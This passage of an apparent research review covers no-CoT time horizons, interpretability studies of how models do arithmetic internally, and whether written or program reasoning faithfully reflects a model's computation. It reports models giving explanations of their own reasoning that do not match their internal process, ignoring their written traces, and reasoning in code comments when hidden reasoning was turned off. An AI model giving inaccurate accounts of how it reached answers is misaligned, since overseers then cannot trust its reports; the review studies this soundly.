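A score of 45% depends as much on the choice of problems as on the model. To get a figure easier to compare, researchers borrowed a method from METR, an organization that tests AI models. Their measure, the no-CoT time horizon, is how long people take to solve problems that the model gets right 50% of the time without written work.

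To find it, they take many problems with known or estimated human solving times and fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1. If t is the human time, the model's chance of success is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s),

where the fit chooses h and s. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the time horizon. The exponent s sets how quickly success falls as problems get longer. With a horizon of 3 minutes and s = 1, a model would solve 75% of one-minute problems and 25% of nine-minute problems.

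In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Greenblatt estimated a horizon of 3.5 minutes for Opus 4.5 on easy contest problems and found that horizons had been doubling about every nine months. The times are Opus 4.5's estimates of how long a typical AIME qualifier would take, and no student was timed. Repeating the problem lengthened the horizons of models that benefited from it by a factor of about 1.3.

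*Think Fast* (Ward and colleagues, June 2026) extended this work by testing 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks. The benchmarks cover mathematics, coding, general knowledge and several skills that matter for AI safety. GPT-5.5 had the longest horizon, about 3 minutes. The horizon had doubled every 373 days on average since 2019 (95% interval 167 to 691 days). For agents that can reason in writing, it had doubled every 182 days, about twice as fast. The two trends separated after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues conclude that most of the progress since then came from written reasoning.

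They also measured each question's difficulty in reasoning tokens instead of human time, using the shortest correct solution from eight attempts by OpenAI's o3-mini. By this measure, GPT-5.5's horizon was about 1,500 tokens, and the doubling time was 437 days (341 to 571).

Estimates for single models are much less certain than the headline figure suggests. The 95% interval for GPT-5.5 runs from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. Some human times came from existing data and small trials, and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest. Using only the questions with measured times gave a similar doubling time, 349 days, but raised the upper end of the interval to 1,883 days.

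Unlike the models, the human solvers could use a calculator. A person with a calculator may solve an arithmetic-heavy word problem in one minute, but the model has to do all the arithmetic internally, so the human's time understates how much work the model has to do. Human time can also overstate that work, because some of the benchmarks include questions of fact, and a model may recall something that a person would have to work out.

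The main estimate uses questions with very short answers because a model that can write at length can reason in its output. When testers turned off Claude Opus 4.5's hidden reasoning on FrontierMath but let it run Python, it wrote long comments in its code, printed something trivial and repeated the process, and its score hardly fell. A program-then-execute test of that kind includes a chain of thought even with hidden reasoning turned off.

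### GPT-6 Astra

Three months after *Think Fast*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.5 on most of these tests. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (September 2026) reports its results on 37 of the benchmarks. The prompt told the model to "Emit the final answer as the very first token of your reply," and the testers confirmed that it used no reasoning tokens. These are its scores on four of the mathematics tests, in percent:

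| Test | Problems | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 500 | 100 | 100 |
| GSM1k | 1,205 | 84 | 97 |
| A-level questions, multiple choice | 605 | 81 | 89 |
| Competition math | 897 | 39 | 77 |

GSM1k consists of newer grade-school problems in the style of GSM8K. In 2022, Codex solved 19.7% of GSM8K with direct answers and 72.0% with programs. The two sets are not identical, but a model that answers immediately can now do better on such problems than Codex did with an interpreter. The numbers in these problems are mostly small, so this doesn't show how GPT-6 Astra would do with the seven-digit numbers in GSM-Hard.

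The competition problems appear to be nearly the same set that Greenblatt put together. Astra's score on them rose another 12.4 points, to about 89.5%, with the numbers from 1 to 500 as filler between the problem and the answer. Opus 4.5 had scored roughly the same nine months earlier with 12,000 reasoning tokens.

The fitted horizon on this set alone is 15 minutes. Resampling the data gives a median of 24 minutes, with an interval of 17 to 41. The UK AI Security Institute's own estimate for mathematics is 30 minutes. Greenblatt's figure for Opus 4.5 was 3.5 minutes, although the human times in the two studies may not match exactly.

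A horizon over all the benchmarks is harder to estimate. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, and the point of 50% success is impossible to locate if success barely falls as tasks get longer. A curve fitted to the 31 short-answer benchmarks gives a horizon of 2.5 hours, with no meaningful upper bound. The testers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks of tasks that take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with an interval of 8 minutes to an hour. The testers' best guess is 15 to 40 minutes. *Think Fast* had projected about 7 minutes for 2028.

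One commenter, whose objection appears in a later copy of the post, saw no reason to assume zero. Judging by the real data, Astra might well solve half of a new set of tasks that take people two to four hours. The commenter concluded instead that Astra has no well-defined horizon, but that any horizon it had would probably be above 8 minutes. This seems right, because the testers' own alternatives produce medians from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours, depending on how many imaginary benchmarks they add and how long the tasks are, so the estimate depends largely on the assumption.

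A single horizon also hides large differences between tasks. On the benchmarks that allow a separate estimate, Astra's horizons range from 15 seconds to 2.6 hours. The shortest is for KenKen, a puzzle in which the digits in each outlined block of a grid must combine to a given total. The horizon for sudoku is about a minute and a half. People usually solve these puzzles by trying a digit, following the consequences and backing up when it fails. A short program with a loop can do this easily, but a model can do little of it in one forward pass.

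*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reports that Astra is far better than GPT-5.6 Sol at multi-hop questions, where a model needs one answer to find the next. For example, to answer "Which element's atomic number is the age at which Euler died?", the model has to recall that Euler died at 76 before it can get to osmium. Astra answers such questions with no reasoning tokens, though it still misses some of the hardest. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* found that filler had already helped the best models of late 2025 on questions of this kind. On a benchmark of chained look-ups, Astra made no mistakes with up to ten links, while GPT-5.5 scored 63%.

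Greater depth could explain progress on such sequential tasks. Redwood Research found that the depth of open models had grown little in recent years, and that developers had relied on longer written reasoning instead. A looped transformer would increase depth by running its layers several times before producing a token. Two passes through 60 layers give the same depth as one pass through 120, with no additional layers to train. Redwood Research considers the public evidence about Astra consistent with such a change, but the cause unclear.

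## What happens inside a model that answers at once

No-CoT scores measure how much a model can do before it writes its first token, but not how it does it. To find out, researchers examine the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the network computes for each token at each layer. In each layer, attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. The hidden state of the prompt's last token determines the first token of the answer.

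Probes and the logit lens read hidden states without changing them. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a quantity, such as a digit, from a hidden state. The logit lens shows which tokens the model would predict if it stopped at a given layer. These methods can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers remove some of the internal activity (ablation) or replace it with activity from a different prompt (patching), and check whether the answer changes.

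### Two paths to one sum

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so they built a replacement model that imitates the MLP layers with 30 million "features", which are easier to label than neurons. They drew a graph of how the features influenced one another on the way to the answer. They identified the features for addition by recording each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

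The graph has two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer and ends in a feature for sums near 92. The other determines the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

The model also uses the 6-plus-9 feature in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In one academic citation, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the 6-plus-9 feature with one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) similarly reports that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

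Lindsey and colleagues also found an intermediate result that the model never wrote down. Given the code `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==`, it answered 27. The features for 4 + 5 pushed the model towards answering 9, but other features detected that another step was needed and passed the 9 on to the multiplication.

These graphs describe the replacement model, which only approximates Claude. The researchers got satisfying insight from them on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are the successes. The examples therefore show that Claude 3.5 Haiku can calculate this way, but not how often it does.

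### The model's own description

In a separate conversation, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But the graph for that conversation contained the same features as before.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but separately learned to add through whatever adjustments improved its predictions. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025), a review from mathematics education, points out that asking a model how it solved a problem only triggers another round of text generation. The explanation could still be accurate, because the new text can draw on the hidden states of earlier tokens. One sum can't show how often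 such explanations are wrong, but a plausible explanation given after a direct answer is weak evidence of how the model found that answer.

### Many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already found similar machinery in four other models, chiefly Llama 3 8B. On prompts such as "226 − 68 =", they replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on an unrelated prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how much the answer probabilities shifted. The components with the largest effects accounted for 96% of the model's performance on such prompts.

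Within those components, about 200 neurons per layer were enough to produce the right answers. Many of them follow a narrow rule. One neuron is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it makes the numbers in that range more likely. Others respond to an operand in a certain range or to an even operand. For 226 − 68, the small effects of many neurons add up to make 158 the most likely token, though no single neuron computes the answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and distinguish it from both a general algorithm and a memorized table of answers.

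The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. When the model made a mistake, it had enough relevant rules, but their combined contribution towards the correct answer was slightly weaker. The researchers defined the rule types themselves after looking at the neurons, so the 91% depends partly on how broad those types are.

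The tracing of Claude largely supports this account, since "near 92" and "ends in 5" are rules of the same kind. Such rules may come from how models represent numbers. In the 2025 conference paper *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, a shape like a spiral staircase. The height gives the number's size, and the angle gives its position in a repeating cycle. They propose that models add by combining rotations, as on a clock face.

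With a cycle of 10, for example, 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324 degrees. The angles add up to 540 degrees, or one and a half turns, which ends at 180 degrees, the position of every number ending in 5. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 could therefore be responding to an angle. Nikankin and colleagues regard such periodic patterns as only part of the mechanism, but the two accounts may describe the same calculation at different levels of detail.

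Other studies have found periodic patterns. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), a probe that looks for numbers arranged on a circle predicted about 85% of the results a model was about to write, while a linear probe did poorly. A more general probe reached 92%. According to the research summary in *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, different families of models share these wave-like representations, and a model is more accurate when its answer follows the wave pattern more closely.

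But the method may depend on how a model reads numbers. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that in models trained from scratch on addition, the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, determines whether periodic patterns emerge. When each number is a single token, several strategies work, and which one a model learns depends partly on chance. Nikankin and colleagues studied models that read each number up to some limit (1,000 for Llama 3 8B) as one token, and they caution that models that read one digit at a time may work differently.

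### From sums to stories

In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested how much of Llama 3 8B's computation they could remove without spoiling its mental arithmetic. In roughly the first half of the layers, they prevented tokens from sharing information about the specific numbers. They then let the last token read from the others in only two layers, after which it had to finish the calculation alone. On sums of the form A + B + C, this reduced model still solved 99.5% of the problems that the full model solved. So the model doesn't need to add A and B at an earlier token and then pass the result to the last one.

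The stripped-down network also worked when the prompt stated the sum in words, as in "The sum of A and B is". It failed when the prompt was a story about John's and Jane's cookies, reproducing 0.5% of the full model's correct answers for addition and 2% for subtraction. It did equally badly on a short Python program that printed the sum. The full model solved at least 99% of all these prompts. Solving even a one-step story problem therefore uses parts of the network that a bare sum doesn't need, so explaining how a model adds is not enough to explain how it solves word problems.

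Cheng and colleagues examined Llama 3 8B's hidden states as it solved one-step word problems. Around layers 13 and 14, the last token's hidden state came to represent the operation, such as addition when someone buys more of something. Information about the numbers reached that token in layers 15 and 16, and the calculation began at layer 18.

Cheng and colleagues confirmed this order by patching hidden states from one story into another. When they copied the layer 14 state from a story requiring 5 + 3 into one requiring 11 − 7, the answer 18 became much more likely, because the model was now adding the second story's numbers. The operation could also come from a story with x and y in place of numbers. Copying the state from a story about x − y into one about 5 + 3 made the model favor 2 over 8.

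The model therefore formalises at least simple stories before it calculates, even when it writes out no steps. This is stronger evidence than the earlier finding that models can write the right expression when asked, because here the model was producing a number. But Cheng and colleagues used only one- or two-step problems, since models of this size often fail longer ones without written work.

### Does the model hold the intermediate quantities?

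In the ticket problem, a solver needs 120 and 96 to get 216. The closest tests of whether a model computes such intermediate values internally use short equations. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B problems in which b is the sum or difference of two digits, and a is a third digit plus or minus b. For example, if b = 2 + 3 and a = 1 + b, then a is 6.

Merin replaced all hidden states at the five positions between the equation for b and the answer position with those from a partner problem. If the model had worked out b early and carried it forward, its answer should have changed to match the partner's b. This happened in only 0.2–0.3% of pairs, compared with 88–90% when Merin replaced the states at the token for one of the original digits. So the model did not carry b forward by itself. It may have worked out b at the answer position, which would fit the results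 of Mamidanna and colleagues. Merin could not rule out that the model carried a weak trace of the final answer, since replacing the states at the five positions produced the partner's answer in 8% of the pairs whose answers differed.

Probes would have been unreliable evidence here. Merin took GSM8K questions and made ten copies of each that differed only in one digit. By comparing the copies, a probe could identify the digit from the last token's hidden state 79–88% of the time on average in three models. An ordinary probe, which sees one prompt at a time, was right 12–27% of the time, where chance is 10%. A probe can therefore miss a value that is present. Even when a probe finds a value, the model may not have computed it, because the inputs also leave traces in the hidden state and the probe may be calculating the value from those.

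Even a value that a probe can reliably read from a model's internal state may play no part in the answer. Merin asked Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of the country that contains a given city. The model never wrote the country's name, but swapping the country's internal representation at the city's token usually changed the answer. At the last token, a probe could read the country 92–100% of the time, but swapping its representation there did not change the answer.

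There is only weak evidence that looped models perform extra steps of calculation. Ouro-1.4B, which can run its layers up to four times, solved 6.5% of GSM8K problems after one loop and 23% after four when answering directly. Almost all of that gain came with the second loop, which also improved results on tests without arithmetic. Merin found weak signs of an unwritten intermediate sum in the model, but it remained unclear whether the model used that sum.

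### Decoding filler tokens

Filler tokens give researchers more positions at which to examine a model's internal computation. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) studied two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on tasks where filler raised their scores. One task is to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, 74 and 6. Another is to find 3da − 79 from a chain of equations such as ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21. The solver needs da = 81 before it can reach the answer, 164. The version of the paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, did not include the equation task.

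On the atomic-number task, the logit lens showed the first number in the early filler tokens, the second in later ones, and their sum in the last layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 got the answer wrong, both numbers were usually still there but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

To test whether the model used this information, Brauer and colleagues moved the stored internal data for the filler tokens from one problem to another. For example, they paired "the age at which Mozart died plus 93" with a different fact plus 93. After the swap, the other problem's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in DeepSeek V3's ranking of possible next tokens. It became the model's answer in only 13% of pairs, and in 6.4% for the equations. They write in the abstract that the transplants "causally swap outputs between examples", but this happened in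 only a minority of pairs. The rise in rank is still good evidence that the model uses what is stored at the filler tokens.

They also built a decoder that predicts the intermediate values from hidden states without any training on the right answers. It lists the tokens that the logit lens finds most often, and another language model picks the most likely from the list. For problems the models had solved, the correct values were among the decoder's top two predictions in 82–94% of cases, compared with 35–85% without the second language model.

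Much of that difference comes from context. The score for DeepSeek V3 on the atomic-number task fell from 82% to 36% when Brauer and colleagues removed everything except numbers from the list, because words such as the names of elements had helped the second model choose. On the equations, which offer no such hints, the decoder found the middle value 82% of the time with or without the second model.

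DeepSeek V3 also produced these intermediate values on the equations when it had no filler. At the answer position, they appeared across the layers in the order of the calculation. Filler spread the same sequence over more tokens. This is better evidence of internal calculation than a probe would give, because the logit lens has no trained classifier that could combine the inputs itself. The result also fits Merin's finding that a much smaller model did not carry the intermediate value forward from earlier tokens.

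The tasks were deliberately simple, and each intermediate value had a name or a number that the lens could find. The method could miss a value that doesn't correspond to any token.

### One changed state and short written steps

One result seems to suggest that small models could solve most problems directly if their hidden states were slightly different. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) started with two models that scored low on GSM8K when answering directly, Llama 3.1 8B at 9% and Qwen 2.5 7B at 20%. Building on the patching method of *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026), they had each model solve a problem in words, then copied hidden states from that solution, one at a time, into the last token of the direct prompt. Some of the copied states made the model answer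 correctly and others did not.

For each question, they used the two groups to calculate a direction, then turned the direct prompt's last hidden state in that direction. This change raised Llama's average accuracy over 25 tasks from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% for chain of thought.

But the change mostly produced a brief chain of thought instead of a direct answer. Outputs averaged 19 tokens instead of one, and the model wrote short intermediate steps where a problem needed calculation. The researchers also had to know the correct answer to build each direction, and an average direction for a whole task gave no improvement. So the experiment shows that a good starting state exists for most questions, but not that the model can reach it on its own.

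### Are correct answers stable?

In *When Shallow Wins*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 61% of 500 GSM8K problems. The evidence doesn't support their conclusion that only 18.4% of those correct answers came from stable reasoning and the other 81.6% from inconsistent computation.

The "implicit reasoning" in this claim is Qwen2.5-Math's standard output, with no instruction to give only the answer. Its score of 61% is three times what Mehrafarin and Konstas measured for a general Qwen model of the same size that had to answer directly. Qwen2.5-Math therefore probably wrote out its steps, and the claim probably isn't about direct answers.

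Sahoo and colleagues' measure of stability is also unconvincing. It compares the model's internal activity in two runs on the same problem, and a score of at least 0.65 counts as stable. By this measure, 18.4% of the correct answers (56 of 305) were stable, compared with 22.6% of the wrong ones (44 of 195). The researchers also combined stability with two other measures in an overall score for faithful reasoning, and found that this score matched correctness most closely when they left stability out.

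Sahoo and colleagues report that this overall score averages 0.79 for correct answers and 0.56 for wrong ones, but also that it correlates negatively with correctness, and both cannot be true of the same data. They acknowledge that their measures lack a theoretical basis and that they tested only about 6% of GSM8K. The share of correct direct answers that rest on reliable computation is still unknown.

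### What a correct answer can rest on

In Lindsey and colleagues' best-known example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The attribution graph contained a two-step route, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, and replacing the Texas features with California features changed the answer to Sacramento. The graph also contained a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that skipped Texas. Both routes contributed to the answer, so the answer alone doesn't show how the model reached it.

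A direct answer of 216 to the ticket problem could likewise come from calculating 120 and 96 and adding them, from rough rules that happen to agree on 216, from recalling a similar problem, or from some combination of these. If the model also answers correctly when the numbers are changed, pure recall is less likely, but a set of narrow rules can also give the right answer for many new numbers. To learn more, a researcher has to change the quantities inside the model and check whether the answer changes to match.

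Outside researchers can do this only with models whose internal states they can access. That excludes GPT-6 Astra, the model with the longest measured no-CoT time horizon.

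## Whether a program shows how the model reasoned

Tracing a model's computation requires access to its internal states, but anyone can read a program that the model wrote. On the ticket problem, a reader who has only the answer 216 can't see how the model got it, but a reader who has the program can see that it multiplies 20 students by 6 dollars and 12 adults by 8 dollars. They can also run it again with 25 students and check that the total rises to 246.

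Mishra and colleagues argued that judging the chain of reasoning matters at least as much as judging the final answer, so they collected programs in Līla to serve as those chains. Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues likewise treat the whole program as the reasoning trace.

### The argument from execution

Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) made the fullest case for programs in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the process behind the model's answer, and plausible if it convinces people. A chain of thought can be plausible without being faithful, because nothing forces the answer to follow from the steps. In one of their GSM8K examples, the model answered 0, which appears nowhere in its written steps.

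Their method has two stages. In the first, called translation, a model turns the question into comments and code. In the comments for a word problem, the model splits the question into smaller ones, notes which depend on others, and quotes the supporting facts. In the second stage, Python runs the code to produce the answer, so the answer has to follow from the code.

Codex solved 72.3% of GSM8K this way. When Lyu and colleagues had Codex write the same kind of chain and then state the answer itself, accuracy fell by 50.8 points, much as in PAL's test without an interpreter. Many of the answers Codex stated itself therefore probably did not follow from its programs.

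More recent models can also write out steps and then not use them. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested 12 open models on tasks where the intermediate steps fully determine the answer. In one task, the model traced a short Python function, writing down each variable's value, and then predicted the output. The researchers changed a value in the trace and asked for the output again.

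Qwen3 235B's original answers agreed with its traces 74% of the time, but its new answers agreed with the edited traces only 17% of the time. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 60% and 47%. Somov and colleagues conclude that models good at code bypass the trace and work out the answer from the function. The gap between the original and edited traces mostly disappeared when models had to pass the trace to a tool that computed the answer.

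Ignoring a trace that contains an error can be sensible, since the model can still see the function. But telling Qwen3 8B that someone might have altered the trace, and that the trace took priority, made no difference on this task. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Kaplan and colleagues (2023) edited ordinary chains of thought and found that how much models relied on them varied greatly by task. They also found that larger, more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most tasks. An interpreter can't bypass the written steps in this way, because it computes the answer from the program alone.

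### What the guarantee leaves out

Lyu and colleagues limit their guarantee to the second stage, running the program. They call the translation stage "still opaque" because the program does not show how the model got from the question to the code.

The guarantee also doesn't make the answer right. *Logic-LM* (2023), which has a model translate logic problems for a solver, describes the reasoning as faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". That condition concerns accuracy rather than faithfulness. A ticket program that swaps the two prices prints the wrong answer, 232, but still shows exactly where 232 came from. Gao and colleagues state the condition more precisely, saying that the final answer is guaranteed to be accurate if the program's steps are correct.

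A program can satisfy a formal definition of faithfulness without showing any reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) requires a chain of thought to determine the answer, capture everything in the prompt that bears on the answer, and be what the model actually uses. The one-line program `print(216)` arguably meets all three requirements, since it contains the answer and the interpreter uses nothing else.

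*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) more strictly requires a faithful explanation to identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they guided the model's decision. For the ticket problem, these factors would include whatever led the model to pair 20 with 6 and not with 8, but the program records only the pairing.

Līla's programs have a similar limit. Mishra and colleagues generated the programs for most of the datasets automatically from existing annotations, so the programs show ways to reach the answer but not necessarily how anyone reasoned. They also scored only the output, so a model that wrote `print(216)` would get full credit if 216 were the correct answer. The score therefore doesn't evaluate the reasoning that the programs were meant to capture.

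Lyu and colleagues checked the reasoning chains by asking crowd workers to judge those that had led to correct answers. The workers rated more than 90% of the chains for word problems as completely correct. They gave that rating to only 66.7% of the chains for StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions, and they were rarely wrong to reject a chain. One chain reached the right answer to a question about Karachi and Alexander the Great through the false claim that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India. Lucky answers like this are common on true-or-false questions but rare on word problems, where a wrong program would have to print the right number.

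### Answers worked out before the code

In code-integrated reasoning, the model can solve a problem in words and run code only afterwards. *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025) reports that models tend to do this with complex calculations, writing code mainly to verify the result. In such cases, the code shows how the model checked its answer, and the text contains the reasoning that produced the answer.

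A mistake in the text can also end up in the code. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (Hwang, Lee and Kang, 2026) describes models that make an arithmetic error in words and copy the wrong value into the program. On the ticket problem, a model might write that the students pay 130 dollars and then run `print(130 + 12*8)`. Python would print 226 without raising an error.

Hwang and colleagues measured how often a model's final answer appeared in the output of at least one of its programs on problems from AIME and other contests. The rate was 74.3% for rStar2, 88.4% for ReTool and 99.2% for their own model, THINC-4B. In the other cases, the model must have produced the final answer in words.

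This measure overstates how much the answers depend on code, because it counts programs that only print a finished answer and long outputs that contain a matching number anywhere. One AIME problem is to count the whole numbers up to 100 that equal a + b + ab for two different positive whole numbers a and b. THINC-4B's second program printed the correct count, 70, followed by a list of all 70 numbers. The list includes most of the whole numbers from 5 to 99, so most wrong answers in that range would also have counted as coming from the code.

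On the same problem, the model began by rewriting a + b + ab as (a + 1)(b + 1) − 1, which turns the question into one about products. It then wrote "let me just brute force this" and first got 70 by testing pairs of numbers, using the product form only for a later check. A reader who took the opening passage as the method would have misunderstood how the model got that number.

In THINC ("thinking in code"), the model writes a short plan in words, then writes only programs until it answers. THINC-4B averaged 78.1% on five contest benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for ASTER-4B, which started from the same base model but alternates between words and code. But when Hwang and colleagues generated the training examples, they prompted the model to put its reasoning in code comments.

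One example in that prompt is about coloring a 100-by-100 grid. The important step, an argument about how wide each block of color must be, appears only in comments. The code only evaluates the resulting formula, `(100 - 2) // (k - 1) + 2`. Python ignores comments, so the argument is an ordinary chain of thought. Lyu and colleagues did not require their comments to match the code, and removing the comments made little difference to accuracy on GSM8K.

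### When the text and the output disagree

A model that reads its program's output still writes the final answer itself, so that answer can differ from the output. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the model must find the square of the smallest distance between the origin and the curve y = x²/2 − 9. The squared distance is x² + (x²/2 − 9)², which has a minimum of 17 when x² = 16. The program printed 17, but the model had reached 18 in its own reasoning and gave 18 as its answer.

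Xu and colleagues used a language model to review more than 32,000 solutions from models trained to use code. Between 40% and 60% of the wrong answers involved a conflict between the text and the code's output, and in over half of the conflicts the model followed its text. For each of four models on each of four datasets, ignoring a correct output accounted for at least 15% of the errors. These shares don't show how often models ignore correct outputs overall, because a model that accepts a correct output usually gets the problem right and so isn't counted among the errors.

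One system tells the model to trust its code's output when it was confident in the code, and to reconsider otherwise. This raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 points, depending on the model.

Other models rely too much on a program's output. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models 300 arithmetic problems and a Python interpreter, then secretly falsified the numbers it returned. They scaled each number up or down by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half of the problems.

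The models gave the false value as their answer 35.5% of the time, and 33.5% of the time on problems they had solved without a tool. GPT-5.4 mini solved 93.1% of the problems without a tool, yet it gave the false value on 49.1% of those. On GSM-Hard, the models gave the false value on an average of 21.4% of the problems they could solve without a tool.

When two Qwen models with visible reasoning adopted a false value, their written reasoning had mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of cases and stated the correct value in 64% to 73%. Six models adopted 40.2% of false values returned by the interpreter, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same outputs in the prompt.

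The two studies may have reached opposite results because their tasks differ. A contest program can easily be wrong, so a model has some reason to prefer its own reasoning to the program's output, whereas an interpreter evaluating a single expression almost never makes a mistake. In both studies, the answer could come from either the code or the text, so reading only one of them can mislead. Using a single program's output as the final answer avoids this ambiguity, but the model then can't catch a bad result.

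### Does agreement between programs mean the answer is right?

A program may be useful evidence about an answer even if it reveals little about the model's reasoning. One can have the model write several programs and check how often their answers agree. This works well if the model is well calibrated, so that, for example, answers it gives with 60% confidence are right 60% of the time.

Kabra, Rangreji and colleagues (2023), in *Program-Aided Reasoners (Better) Know What They Know*, compared the calibration of PAL and chain of thought. They had four models attempt each problem ten times and took the share of attempts that agreed on an answer as the model's confidence in it. They then grouped the problems by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

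error = sum over groups of (share of problems in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model is 90% confident on 60% of the problems but right on only 75% of those, and is 50% confident on the rest and right on half of them. Its error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. Lower is better. In the table, the first number in each cell is for chain of thought and the second is for programs:

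| Problem set | Problems | text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 70B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.04 / 0.03 | 0.05 / 0.03 | 0.19 / 0.07 | 0.06 / 0.08 |
| GSM-Hard | 1,319 | 0.15 / 0.07 | 0.13 / 0.05 | 0.07 / 0.03 | 0.12 / 0.14 |
| Counting objects | 250 | 0.29 / 0.02 | 0.38 / 0.03 | 0.17 / 0.14 | 0.08 / 0.06 |
| Working out dates | 360 | 0.19 / 0.11 | 0.17 / 0.13 | 0.09 / 0.18 | 0.06 / 0.05 |
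| Repeating words | 32 | 0.20 / 0.06 | 0.18 / 0.16 | 0.18 / 0.23 | 0.11 / 0.17 |

Programs were better calibrated than chain of thought in 15 of the 20 comparisons, including all ten with OpenAI's models. But on GSM8K, the OpenAI models were already well calibrated with chain of thought, and programs lowered their calibration error by only 0.01 to 0.02.

Programs were also more accurate in most cases, which could explain their better calibration. After adjusting for accuracy, Kabra and colleagues still found that programs lowered calibration error by 0.103 for the OpenAI models. The reduction for the Llama models was 0.010, which is indistinguishable from zero.

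Their explanation is that programs vary less than prose. A typical program sets up its variables, calculates, and returns a result, and mostly only the calculation differs between attempts. Similar programs tend to give the same answer, and right answers tend to come from similar solutions. Not all of their data fits this explanation. On GSM8K, Llama 2 13B's programs were much more alike than its chains of thought, yet slightly worse calibrated.

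Making a model's outputs too similar also raises the error. Kabra and colleagues made Llama 2 70B's outputs more uniform by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. On GSM8K, the error for programs was 0.07 at the default temperature of 1.0 and 0.036 at 0.5, but 0.257 at 0.1. At 0.1, the model gives nearly the same answer every time, whether or not it is right. If all ten programs repeat the same misreading, the model would appear fully confident in a wrong answer at any temperature. The four models date from 2023 or earlier, so these figures may not hold for current ones.

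### Using a program to check a written solution

Researchers can also check the two formats against each other. Toh, Ghosal and Poria (2024), in *Not All Votes Count!*, had a model solve each problem 16 times in words. A second model translated each solution into Python, and the researchers discarded any solution whose answer differed from its program's output. They then chose the most common answer among the remaining solutions, or among all 16 if none remained.

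They tested 13 small open models on eight sets of problems, and the filter matched or beat ordinary voting almost everywhere. These are some of the GSM8K results, with the percentage of problems solved:

| Model | Voting on the same kind of written solution | Voting after the program check |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.3 | 59.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.5 | 83.2 |
| Phi-3-mini | 92.2 | 93.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 | 93.2 |

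Toh and colleagues suggest that weaker models gain more because they make more calculation errors. The choice of translator may also explain part of the gain. Phi-3-mini, a much better solver than Llama 2 7B, translated all the GSM8K solutions. If it corrected mistakes as it translated, the check was partly a comparison with a stronger model's answer. When Phi-3-mini checked its own solutions, the gain was less than one point. On MATH, GPT-4o translated the solutions, and Llama 2 13B rose from 8.0% with its best voting method to 17.4%.

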